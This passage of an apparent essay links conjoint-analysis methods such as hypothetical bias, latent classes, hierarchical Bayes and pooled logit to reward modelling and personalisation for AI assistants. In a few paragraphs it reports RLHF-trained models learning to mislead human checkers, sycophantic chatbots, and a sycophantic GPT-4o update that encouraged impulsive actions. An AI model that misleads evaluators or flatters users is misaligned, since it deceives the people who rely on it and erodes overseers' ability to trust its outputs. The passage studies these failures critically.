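Quotes from two market research firms imply that, with 100 respondents, each percentage point of accuracy above chance would cost about €512 with standard hypothetical questions and €306 with incentives. Incentives stop being cheaper somewhere above 600 respondents, because each additional respondent adds to the cost of the rewards but does little for accuracy. Incentives are also impractical for cars, prescription drugs and products that don't exist yet, and commercial researchers seldom use them.

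The standard method with incentives and the adaptive method without them predicted choices about equally well, but they would lead a manager to very different prices. For every possible version of the food processor, the researchers calculated the highest price at which each person would still buy, and took the median. Averaged over all versions, the median was €370 for the standard method without incentives and €357 with them, compared with €193 for the adaptive method without incentives and €169 with them.

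The researchers favour the adaptive estimates and suspect that the gap comes from the adaptive method's summed and randomly varied prices. They haven't tested that explanation, and the hit rates alone can't show which price is right.

Reward models have the same weakness. Two models can rank nearly every pair of answers the same way but differ in how far apart they score the answers. Policy training depends on the size of these score gaps, but accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure it.

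### Evidence from outside the laboratory

An incentive-aligned holdout task is still part of a study. Health researchers have gone further by comparing predictions with records of who took a vaccine, attended a screening or collected a prescription. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten such studies, updating Quaife and colleagues' 2018 analysis of six.

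They reported the share of people whose choice the model predicted correctly, separately for those who accepted an offer (*sensitivity*) and those who declined (*specificity*).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 analysis | 88% | 34% |
| 2025 analysis | 89% | 52% |
| 2025 analysis without three studies by one author | 85% | 39% |

A specificity of 52 percent means that the models wrongly predicted acceptance for almost half of the people who declined. This error matters most when few people accept. Suppose a clinic offers a new service to 1,000 patients and 300 take it up. With the 2025 figures, the model correctly identifies 267 of these 300, but it also predicts that 336 of the other 700 will come. The clinic prepares for 603 patients, about twice as many as it gets. If 900 of the 1,000 took up the service, the same model would predict 849, which is close enough for most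 purposes.

The rise in specificity from 34 to 52 percent is weak evidence that choice experiments have become better at identifying people who will decline. Much of the rise depends on three studies that share an author, and without them specificity is 39 percent. Zhang and colleagues treat one of the three, the 2019 Dutch study, as a comparison with real-world choices, even though it predicted answers to a hypothetical survey question. They list a specificity of 94 percent for its flu vaccination survey, the highest in the analysis. The confidence interval around the pooled 52 percent is also wide, from 32 to 72 percent.

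People may accept offers too readily in surveys because saying yes is easier than following through. Attending a screening test, for example, takes an appointment and a free morning. Quaife and colleagues found that 65 percent of the wrong predictions in their data were for people who were predicted to accept but didn't.

But low specificity can also arise without hypothetical bias. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a 90 percent chance of accepting. If we turn these chances into yes-or-no predictions, we predict yes for everyone, so specificity is zero even though the forecast of total uptake is exactly right.

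Something like this may have happened in a Dutch study of bowel cancer screening by Huls and de Bekker-Grob. Of 568 people, 520 went for screening and 48 didn't, and the model correctly predicted only 3 of the 48. It was right about 90 percent of people overall, slightly fewer than if it had predicted that everyone would go. The result was similar in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015), which studied parents deciding whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B. According to the counts in the 2025 analysis, the model correctly predicted 6 of the 39 parents who declined and was right about 80 percent of parents overall. Predicting that every parent would vaccinate would have been right for 84 percent.

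Some of the health studies may also overstate how well the method predicts behaviour. Quaife and colleagues point out that researchers often tracked behaviour for only some of the people who took the survey. If those who accepted the offer were easier to track, the models would look more accurate than they were. In one study of chlamydia screening, patients filled in the questionnaire just before a doctor offered them the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the survey may have helped these patients decide.

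Forecasts for whole groups have ranged from good to very poor. In rural Tanzania, researchers predicted that 56.7 percent of women would give birth at home, and 60.8 percent did. Green and colleagues report that a conjoint study of EZ-Pass, the electronic toll system introduced in New York and New Jersey, forecast 49 percent use, and that actual use was 44 percent seven years later. That is impressive for a service most drivers had never tried, but it is a single case, and practitioners are more likely to write about their successes.

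Dutch hospital patients were much harder to predict. Researchers used their survey answers to predict that 58.5 percent of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7 percent did. Most of the others went to hospitals nearby. Among cataract patients, the forecast was 53.6 percent and the actual share was 34.4 percent. People may find it easy to put quality above distance when they don't have to make the journey, or they may have followed a referral, which the survey left out.

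*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested whether surveys can recover the influence of individual attributes on real votes. From 1970 to 2003, many Swiss municipalities held referendums on which immigrants should become citizens (MIT News). Before each vote, citizens received an official description of the applicant, which made the decision unusually similar to a conjoint task. In the study, survey respondents judged invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes, and their answers were compared with the votes. The best design showed two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates of each attribute's effect were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the referendums.

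This success is compatible with the low specificity in the health studies. The Swiss voters had similar information to the survey respondents, and voting took little more effort than answering a question, whereas patients had to arrange an appointment and turn up. Conjoint surveys seem to do best when the real decision resembles the survey, and worse when people have to go out of their way to act on what they said. The Swiss study also compared average effects, so errors about individual voters could cancel out, whereas a hit rate counts each one.

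### Annotators and the people who use the answers

Almost all annotation is hypothetical in the conjoint sense. An annotator who picks the better of two answers about a tax return, for example, doesn't have to file a return using that answer. A direct mechanism for annotators would have them ask about their own problems and then act on the answer they picked. Paying them to agree with one another is easier, but it has the same flaw as the tablet study, because it rewards them for predicting what other annotators will say.

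Even with real stakes, people could choose an answer that doesn't benefit them. The restaurant test ended when the diners ordered, so its hit rate doesn't depend on whether they enjoyed the meal. Such a test is enough for a restaurant that wants to forecast orders, but the developer of an assistant also needs to know whether the code runs and whether the advice was good.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both preferences and results. More than 200 programmers worked on coding tasks with help from language models of different quality. The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted or copied a model's suggestions, and how productive they were. Models with better scores on automatic coding tests made programmers more productive, though by less than you'd expect from the scores. Programmers' preferences between models did not track how well they performed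 with them, even though they were using the suggestions in their own work. The study compared only a handful of models, so it can't rule out a modest relationship.

Training on people's judgements can make those judgements less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check answers from a model before and after it was trained with human feedback. After training, the model was no better at the tasks but more convincing. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. A holdout test on fresh judgements by the same people could miss this, because a reward model that shared their mistakes would score well.

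One possible remedy is to ask for judgements after the consequences are visible. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise customers in an online marketplace, among other settings. With immediate feedback, customers' ratings rose during training while the actual benefit they got from the advice fell. An assistant could please a customer by being too optimistic about a product, and the customer would discover this only after buying it. The researchers then showed evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave a rating, and the resulting assistants served customers better. Most of the customers in training were simulated too, but the researchers also ran an evaluation with people.

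People don't necessarily judge advice well even when it concerns their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic responses, which told them what they wanted to hear, became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments measured intentions rather than later behavior, so these results may not predict what people do either. But they suggest that a personal stake doesn't keep people from rewarding flattery.

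OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

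These ratings came from real users with real questions, so they avoided the most obvious weakness of annotation. But people usually rate an answer by how it feels when they read it, before acting on its advice by, for example, quitting a job or sending an angry message. Only some users rate answers, and they may not be typical. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings from the other changes, so we can't tell from its account how much of the problem the ratings caused.

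OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to release the model based on the positive results. It later said it would add such a test and give more weight to testers' concerns.

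## How can a model allow for people who want different things?

Suppose half of an assistant's users like long answers and half like short ones. A long answer has a part-worth of 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. A single model fitted to everyone's choices puts the part-worth at zero and predicts that every user has a 50 percent chance of picking either length. A model with the correct part-worth for each user would predict a 73 percent chance that the user picks the length they like.

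Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a general rule for how much it can help to know who the user is. Let p be the probability that a particular user prefers answer A to answer B. If a developer has to pick one answer for everybody, the largest share of users it can please is the average of p or one minus that average, whichever is larger. If the developer can pick after learning who the user is, that share becomes the average of the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never lower. The two shares are equal when all users lean towards the same answer, even if some lean further than others, so knowing the user improves the pick only when users disagree about which answer is better.

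### Separate models and latent classes

The most direct approach is to fit a separate model to each person. With ratings, the analyst runs one regression per respondent:

score = aₙ + bₙ · x + error

Here x is a profile's list of ones and zeros, and bₙ is the list of part-worths for person n. Each person's estimates depend only on their own answers, so everyone has to rate more profiles than there are unknowns. Commercial studies have often fallen short of this. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) cites a 1989 survey of commercial practice that found a median of 16 judgements per respondent, which is too few even for a study with eight attributes of three levels each, since that has 17 unknowns. The problem is worse with choices, because each one carries less information than a rating.

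A *latent class* model assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own part-worths. Nobody tells the analyst who belongs to which group. The probability of all the answers that one person gave is

P(answers) = Σₖ αₖ × Πₛ P(answer s | bₖ)

where αₖ is the share of people in class k and bₖ is that class's list of part-worths. The product runs over the person's answers. The analyst looks for the shares and part-worths that make everyone's answers most probable.

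The fitted model can then estimate an individual's preferences. In the example with two equal camps, if someone picks the long answer in four choices out of five, the odds that they belong to the long-answer camp are about 20 to 1. The model estimates their part-worth at 0.9, the average of the two camps' part-worths weighted by these odds.

This only works if the same person answers several questions and the dataset records who made each choice. If each user chose just once between a long and a short answer, half of the divided population would pick the long one. The same would happen if every user were indifferent, so we couldn't tell the two populations apart. If each user made two such choices, 61 percent of the divided population would pick the same length both times, compared with 50 percent of the indifferent one.

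Analysts must decide how many classes to use, usually with a criterion that rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. In the study by Andrews and colleagues, each additional class added 15 parameters. The fitting procedure can also stop at a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall, so analysts may have to rerun it from several starting points.

### Mixed logit and hierarchical Bayes

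A *mixed logit* model replaces the classes with a continuous distribution of part-worths, f(b):

P(answers) = ∫ Πₛ P(answer s | b) f(b) db

The analyst chooses the shape of f, usually the bell-shaped normal distribution, and estimates its averages, variances and correlations. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so software draws many lists of part-worths from f, calculates the probability of the person's answers under each list, and averages these probabilities.

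In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem lets the analyst choose the distribution of tastes, so it doesn't guarantee that a bell curve will fit well. Here, too, repeated choices from the same person help separate lasting differences between people from noise. Statistical packages have versions of mixed logit for such data, such as Stata's *cmxtmixlogit*. British government guidance for transport modellers, *Mixed Logit Models*, lists varying tastes and repeated choices among the situations in which a simple logit can be too restrictive.

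*Hierarchical Bayes* usually starts from the same two assumptions as a mixed logit with a normal distribution:

bₙ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

P(answer s of person n) = logit formula with part-worths bₙ

Here μ holds the average part-worths and Σ their variances and correlations. The analyst starts with vague beliefs about μ and Σ. A program then alternates between drawing plausible part-worths for each person, given that person's answers and the current μ and Σ, and drawing a new μ and Σ, given everyone's part-worths. After thousands of rounds, the average of a person's draws is the estimate for that person. A mixed logit can also produce individual estimates, but that takes an additional calculation.

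Because it borrows from the rest of the sample, the method can work with fewer answers per person than there are part-worths. For a single part-worth with normal errors, the combined estimate is

w × own estimate + (1 − w) × population average

w = variance across people / (variance across people + error variance)

Suppose the part-worth of citations averages 0.4 across people, with a variance of 1, and one person's answers give an estimate of 2.0. If the error variance of that estimate is 3, w is 1/4 and the combined estimate is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the error variance is one third, w is 3/4 and the combined estimate is 1.6. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. Reducing the error variance from 3 to one third takes about nine times as many answers of the same kind.

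The amount of shrinkage also depends on how much people differ. If the variance across people were only 0.1, the person with an error variance of 3 would get an estimate of 0.45. The model would treat most of the distance between 2.0 and 0.4 as noise, because hardly anyone else would be that far from the average.

### When the population is split into camps

A normal distribution has its peak at the average, where there may be no people. Suppose all users care a lot about length, but half have a part-worth of 2 for it and the other half have −2. The average is 0 and the variance is 4. A normal distribution with this average and variance puts 38 percent of people between −1 and 1, so a company that relied on it would wrongly conclude that more than a third of its users hardly care about length.

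The estimates for individuals are also less accurate. If someone's own answers suggest 2.0 with an error variance of 3, the bell-shaped model shrinks the estimate to 1.1. A latent class model that included the camps would put the odds that this person likes long answers at about 14 to 1 and would estimate 1.7. The assumed shape matters less when each person gives more answers. With an error variance of one third, the bell-shaped model gives 1.85.

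A different weakness of latent classes is that they treat everyone in a class as identical. An individual's estimate is an average of the class part-worths, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme class. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues, the true part-worths had an average range of 3.2, while the estimates had a range of 2.9 with hierarchical Bayes and 2.0 with latent classes. The narrower range matters to a company that wants to know how many people would pay an unusually high price.

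A *mixture of normals* combines the two ideas by giving each class its own bell curve, so people can differ within a class as well as between classes. A *Dirichlet process mixture* also estimates the number of bell curves from the data. Both are harder to fit and interpret, and their flexibility helps only if there are enough data.

### How much accuracy do these models gain?

Two experiments with students show how much the answer depends on the product. In *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis* (1989), Green and Helsen had 99 business students rate 18 apartments that varied in walking time to class, noise, safety, condition, size and rent. They compared fitting a separate regression for each student with several methods that borrow information from similar students. One, from Hagerty, adjusted each student's ratings to reflect what they had in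 common with other students' ratings. Another, from Kamakura, clustered students and gave everyone in a cluster the same part-worths.

None of this clearly improved the predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings of 16 further apartments was between 0.70 and 0.75 for every method. The methods correctly predicted each student's favourite out of eight apartments 53 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The experiment had only 45 and 54 students in its two groups, so it could have missed a modest gain. Hagerty and Kamakura had each found gains in their own data, though Hagerty tested on only two profiles and Kamakura on nine.

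The same choice of method made a large difference in Krieger and colleagues' study of sporty cars. Predictions from each student's own ratings had an average correlation of about 0.7 with that student's holdout answers. The correlation was about 0.45 for models that put students into clusters or latent classes, 0.40 for a single pooled model, and 0.60 for the students' direct answers.

Much of the contrast probably comes from the products. Most students want a quiet, safe and cheap apartment, but they don't agree on the best colour or make of car. Four colours and four makes allow 16 combinations of favourites, but the latent class model found only two stable classes. Each student also rated 32 cars, which gave the separate regressions plenty of data to estimate 15 unknowns per student.

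In real data nobody knows the true part-worths, so Andrews and colleagues used simulated respondents. In each dataset, 150 respondents rated 18 or 27 profiles with six attributes. The researchers drew the part-worths from two or three groups and added differences within each group, which violated the assumptions of both latent classes and hierarchical Bayes. The table gives the typical error in a person's estimated part-worths when noise made up 5 or 35 percent of the variance in ratings.

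| Model | 5% noise | 35% noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent classes | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Separate regressions | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| One pooled regression | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The average difference between latent classes and hierarchical Bayes is too small to be statistically reliable. Separate regressions fitted the observed ratings best but had more than twice the error of these two models, because they also fitted the noise. The separate regressions had moderate errors when people answered consistently, which may be why they did so well with the apartments and cars. They also predicted each person's favorite holdout profile about as well as latent classes did, which is possible because inaccurate part-worths can still rank the right profile first.

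Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2023) tested the bell curve most directly, in *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis*. They simulated 240 choice studies, each with 600 respondents split into two, three or four camps, and fitted five models to each study.

| Model | Hit rate on holdout choices | Typical error in part-worths |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled logit | 76.5% | 2.47 |
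| Latent classes | 83.5% | 2.16 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, one bell curve | 83.2% | 1.65 |
| Mixture of normals | 83.8% | 2.61 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 82.4% | 3.09 |

Allowing for differences between people added 6 to 7 points to the hit rate, but how the model did so hardly mattered. Hierarchical Bayes with a single bell curve even had the smallest errors in part-worths, though it should fit people who fall into separate camps poorly. The part-worths from the two most flexible models correlated with the true ones about as well as those from hierarchical Bayes, at 0.96 or 0.97. Much of their extra error was therefore probably in the overall size of the part-worths, which doesn't affect hit rates.

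These results don't show that assuming a bell curve is safe in general. Every simulated respondent made at least 16 choices, and their part-worths were large relative to the noise, so their own answers could outweigh the pull towards the middle. The camps were also similar, because the researchers started from one set of average part-worths between −5 and 5 and moved each one up or down by about 1 or 2 for each camp. This is probably why the pooled model still got three quarters of the choices right. It would have done worse with camps that wanted opposite things.

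Goeken and colleagues also review other studies. In simulations by Otter and co-authors (2004), latent classes recovered part-worths and predicted choices better than a continuous distribution when there were few answers per person. In eleven real choice studies analysed by Voleti and co-authors (2017), the Dirichlet process mixture predicted best and hierarchical Bayes came second on average. So the Dirichlet process mixture had an advantage on real data that it didn't have in the simulation.

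But the choice of model matters a great deal if a company wants to know how many camps there are. A latent class model found the right number in 82 percent of the simulated studies, including all those with camps of equal size. The Dirichlet process mixture found it in 14 percent and the mixture of normals in 2 percent, at least with the researchers' main selection method. A model can therefore predict individual choices well and still get the number of camps wrong.

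### Reward models with personal weights

Reward models usually pool everyone's judgements. Barreto and colleagues instead give each person their own weights on a shared set of features:

r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · wₕ

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ is a list of feature scores that a neural network calculates the same way for everyone. The weights wₕ are specific to person h and correspond to part-worths. The features correspond to attributes, but the network learns them during training, so nobody has to name them.

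Training uses ordinary comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the person who made the judgement. The program fits the shared network and all the annotators' weights together, using the two-option logit formula. For a new user, it freezes the network and fits only that user's weights to a few of their comparisons. This step is the ordinary logit from conjoint analysis, with the learned features in place of the ones and zeros.

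Hierarchical Bayes would also pull a new user's weights towards those of earlier annotators. Barreto and colleagues' objective for fitting the new user's weights has no term that does this. Their method instead draws on earlier annotators when it learns the shared features, which limit how users can differ. But some of their experiments fit 32 weights to 10 comparisons, and with so few answers, pulling the weights towards those of earlier annotators might well help.

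The experiment used about 61,000 pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, but replaced the original judgements with those of invented annotators. Each annotator either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible annotators. The reward model started from a language model with two billion parameters and was given the annotators' choices but not the 13 features. It then had to predict the choices of 500 new annotators.

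Given ten comparisons from each new annotator, the model with 32 learned features correctly predicted about 70 percent of that annotator's other choices. Refitting the final layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve it. So most of the gain seems to have come from keeping annotators' judgements separate while learning the features. Training a network on pooled judgements does little to make it represent features that half of the annotators like and half dislike.

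Thirty comparisons were enough for good results, and more helped only slightly. With at least 32 features, the personalised model's accuracy hardly fell when annotators disagreed more, while the ordinary reward model's did fall. When each model picked the best of up to 40 responses to a prompt, the annotators preferred the personalised model's pick more often, and its lead grew with the number of responses.

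Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Both are far behind current models, so this isn't good evidence against personalising by prompt today. The invented annotators also had tastes that a language model wouldn't predict, such as liking adverbs while disliking length.

Barreto and colleagues then tried something closer to real preferences. They used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for users of UltraFeedback, and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Each reflects the judgements of many real people. Each stand-in took a turn as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons. The personalised model matched or clearly beat the unadapted one in most cases. But the researchers had first removed every example on which at most two stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the gain on ordinary prompts would probably be smaller.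 They expect larger gains with real individuals, because averaging smooths out some of the differences between the stand-ins, but they haven't tested this.

Other personalised models exist, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. An earlier method by Poddar and co-authors compresses a user's previous comparisons into a hidden variable that the reward model takes as an input. Its published accuracy on UltraFeedback was 61.5 percent for annotators who had appeared in training, and Barreto and colleagues got 61.6 percent when they imitated that test. In 2025, two other groups proposed the same design of shared features and personal weights. The method from Shenfeld's group also selects the most informative comparisons for each new user, much as adaptive conjoint analysis does.

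Developers who want to personalise also have to decide how to spread their comparisons over annotators. Suppose m annotators each judge n pairs. In the error bound that Barreto and colleagues derive, the main quantity is

(V_within / n + V_between) / m

where V_within is how much a model's loss varies across one annotator's pairs, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between annotators. More pairs per annotator reduce only V_within / n. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 annotators with one pair each make this quantity about 50 times smaller than ten annotators with 100 pairs each. Taken alone, the bound therefore favours one comparison per annotator. But a single comparison says very little about an annotator's weights, just as a single choice couldn't reveal the two camps. A developer who wants personal weights needs many annotators and several comparisons from each.

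### Groups and stated values

A developer could also adapt a model to groups rather than individuals, but demographic groups may be a poor choice. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, used a language model to write *value profiles*, short descriptions of values that could explain a person's judgements. The profiles kept more than 70 percent of the information useful for predicting that person's other judgements. Sorensen then grouped people by their profiles, and these groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. Latent class analysts also group people by their answers rather than by age or sex.

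A written profile has an advantage over a list of 32 weights because a user can read and correct it. The assistant must also be able to act on it, but Sorensen found that current methods for training models to follow instructions make them worse at adapting to subjective judgements. An alternative method, which used more than 40 datasets with varied answers, reduced this problem. A system built on this method predicted individuals' subjective judgements better than any earlier system.

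*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stated profile, such as high helpfulness and low verbosity, instead of comparisons. A language model scores each response on every attribute, and the program picks the response whose scores are closest to the profile. This lets someone ask for a moderate length, which a single weight on length can't express because it makes longer answers either always better or always worse. In tests on moral questions and on ordinary prompts, the method matched the requested profiles better than two earlier approaches. But the researchers set those profiles themselves. Real users would have to state their own, and conjoint studies suggest that people struggle to report how much each attribute matters to them when there are many.

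### One answer for everyone

Some decisions can't differ between users. A developer has to choose a default for people who haven't made any comparisons, and an assistant that writes a public notice has many readers at once. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. Barreto and colleagues point out that always giving the more popular answer leaves 49 percent of people dissatisfied every time, while giving the first answer 51 percent of the time and the second 49 percent of the time leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A developer can't determine which policy is fairer just by estimating each person's weights more accurately.

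They also don't settle how to combine preferences of different strengths. Suppose length has a part-worth of 0.5 for 60 percent of users and −1.5 for the other 40 percent. A majority vote favours long answers, but the average part-worth is −0.3, which favours short ones. The average makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Choices can't show whether it does, because some people's part-worths may be larger just because they answer more consistently.

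Developers also have to decide which weights users may change. Barreto and colleagues suggest supplementing the learned features with ones for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. If users could set every weight, someone who rewards flattery would get more of it, and someone who prefers confident answers might get less accurate ones. A developer can prevent this by fixing the weights on some features for everyone, but then has to choose those weights without relying on each user's preferences.

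## What does a single model fitted to everyone's choices measure?

Suppose 70 percent of an assistant's users mildly like answers that open with a joke, and the other 30 percent strongly dislike them. Including a joke rather than leaving it out has a utility of +1 for the first group and −5 for the second. The average is −0.8, so a developer who wanted the highest average utility would drop the joke. But when users choose between the two versions, the first group picks the joke 73 percent of the time and the second almost never does, so users pick the joke in 51 percent of all comparisons. A *pooled logit*, meaning one logit model fitted to everyone's choices, therefore gives the joke a utility of +0.06, and an assistant trained on that score would learn to include it.

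The example follows one by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, who also let the minority's dislike grow:

| Minority's utility | Average utility | Joke wins | Pooled logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| −5 | −0.8 | 51.4% | 0.06 |
| −50 | −14.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

Between the last two rows, the average utility falls sharply, but the choices hardly change. The majority's choices alone give the joke a 51.2 percent share, and the minority can't push it lower even by rejecting the joke every time. More data wouldn't help, because these shares already assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

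### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled logit ranks options by their *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the probability that people choose it over another option, averaged equally over all the other options. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them.

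The result holds because, as described earlier, a model fitted by maximum likelihood reproduces totals. If each option has its own utility, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as people gave it. An option with a higher fitted utility also has a better predicted chance against any given opponent. So if people compare all pairs equally often, options with higher utilities must have more wins.

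Ranking by wins can give odd results. Suppose users always pick the answer they like better, and there are three answers:

| Answer | Utility for 60% of users | Utility for 40% of users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60 percent of users prefer it to each of the others. But the pooled logit puts B first, because everyone prefers B to C and those wins count as much as any others. Without C, A would come first, so the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the annotators see. Users also have a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40 percent of its comparisons and A would come first.

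Siththaranjan and colleagues also show why strong feelings count for so little. When choices are consistent, as in this table, an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. The minority ranks A last whether its utility to them is 0 or −1,000, so A's Borda count is the same in both cases.

A pooled logit does rank options by average utility if people disagree about all of them in the same way. More exactly, the gap between a person's utility for an option and the average must be independent across options and have the same distribution for each, with some mild conditions on its shape. The joke example breaks this condition because users disagree only about the joke.

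Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. Mentioning the grant would produce higher average utility. However, the researchers don't consider maximising average utility always safer, because a system that does so can end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences.

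Pooling can cause trouble even when annotators disagree because they were given different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Researchers trained one reward model on each set of judgments and a third on both. They then tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52 percent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4 percent, and the combined model in 25 percent.

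They reduced the last figure with a model that learns a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. The range is wide where the training judgements conflict. When they scored each response by the bottom of its range, the model ranked the harmful response higher in only 13 percent of pairs, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The method didn't require data on which instruction each judgement was based on.

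### Who counts for more

Real reward models don't have a separate utility for every possible answer. They score answers by their features, so Aouad and colleagues ask what pooling does to the weights on those features. Let b be one person's list of part-worths and B the pooled list. For each comparison, let d be the difference between the two answers' features. The person picks the first answer with probability σ(d·b), where σ is the two-option logit formula. The pooled fit satisfies

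average of σ(d·B) × d = average of σ(d·b) × d

The left side averages over comparisons and the right side over comparisons and people. As before, the totals match, but here they match for each feature.

Now assume that the differences d follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a table of variances and correlations Σ. For such data, a result called Stein's lemma says that the average of any smooth function of d times d itself equals Σ times the function's average slope. The slope of σ(d·b) is P(1 − P) × b, where P is the person's probability of picking the first answer. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

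B ∝ average over people of weight(b) × b

weight(b) = average over comparisons of P(1 − P)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a positive multiplier." The factor P(1 − P), which also measures how informative an answer is, is close to zero for someone whose choice is almost certain. The pooled model therefore averages everyone's part-worths, giving the least weight to the people with the most predictable choices.

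To apply this to the opening example, suppose answers vary in how jokey they are and the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 1. The weight is 0.207 for a user with a part-worth of 1 and 0.075 for one with −5. The pooled part-worth then has the sign of

0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.075 × 5 = 0.145 − 0.113 = +0.032

With equal weights it would have been negative. Aouad and colleagues say that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit, which seems to overstate the effect. For normally distributed data, the weight eventually becomes inversely proportional to the strength of the preference, so weight times strength levels off at about 0.40 per person. Someone with a very strong preference still counts, but no more than others with strong preferences.

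Whether this is a flaw depends on whether people with larger part-worths care more or just answer more consistently, and choices can't show which. If the 30 percent really suffer from the jokes, the pooled model gives them too little weight. If they care no more than anyone else and just answer very consistently, their −5 overstates what they feel, and a plain average of part-worths would give them too much weight.

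### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the model differently. The usual penalty depends on the predicted probability, so the model has to match how often people choose each answer. Their *sign estimator* depends only on which answer has the higher score. It finds the weights that give the chosen answer the higher score in as many comparisons as possible.

The method relies on the assumption that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that for every person above it, another is equally far below. Suppose a feature has an average part-worth of 1, with half of users at 5 and half at −3. The answer with the feature wins 52 percent of the time, so the majority choice matches the positive average. In general, if the average difference in utility between two answers is zero, symmetric deviations cancel and the vote splits evenly. Any positive average difference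 raises the share above half. Under symmetry, the majority's choice in every pair therefore agrees with average utility. The bell curve that analysts usually assume in a mixed logit satisfies this assumption.

The usual pooled logit can misestimate average part-worths even when they are distributed symmetrically. In the paper's counterexample, half of users have part-worths of 2 and −1 for two features, say citations and warmth, and the other half have 0 and 1, so the averages are 1 and 0. The second half make less predictable choices, so the fit gives them more weight (0.207 against 0.141). For uncorrelated normal features, it values warmth at about 23 percent as much as citations, although warmth's average value is zero. With enough varied data, the sign estimator would correctly value warmth at zero.

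To test the method, the researchers used 200 personas, simulated respondents based on long interviews with real people. A language model estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities the researchers worked out each persona's weights on 2,880 features and treated the average of those weights as the true values. They then generated choices and fitted both models.

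| | Usual fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs where the model disagrees with the true average | 12% | 8% |

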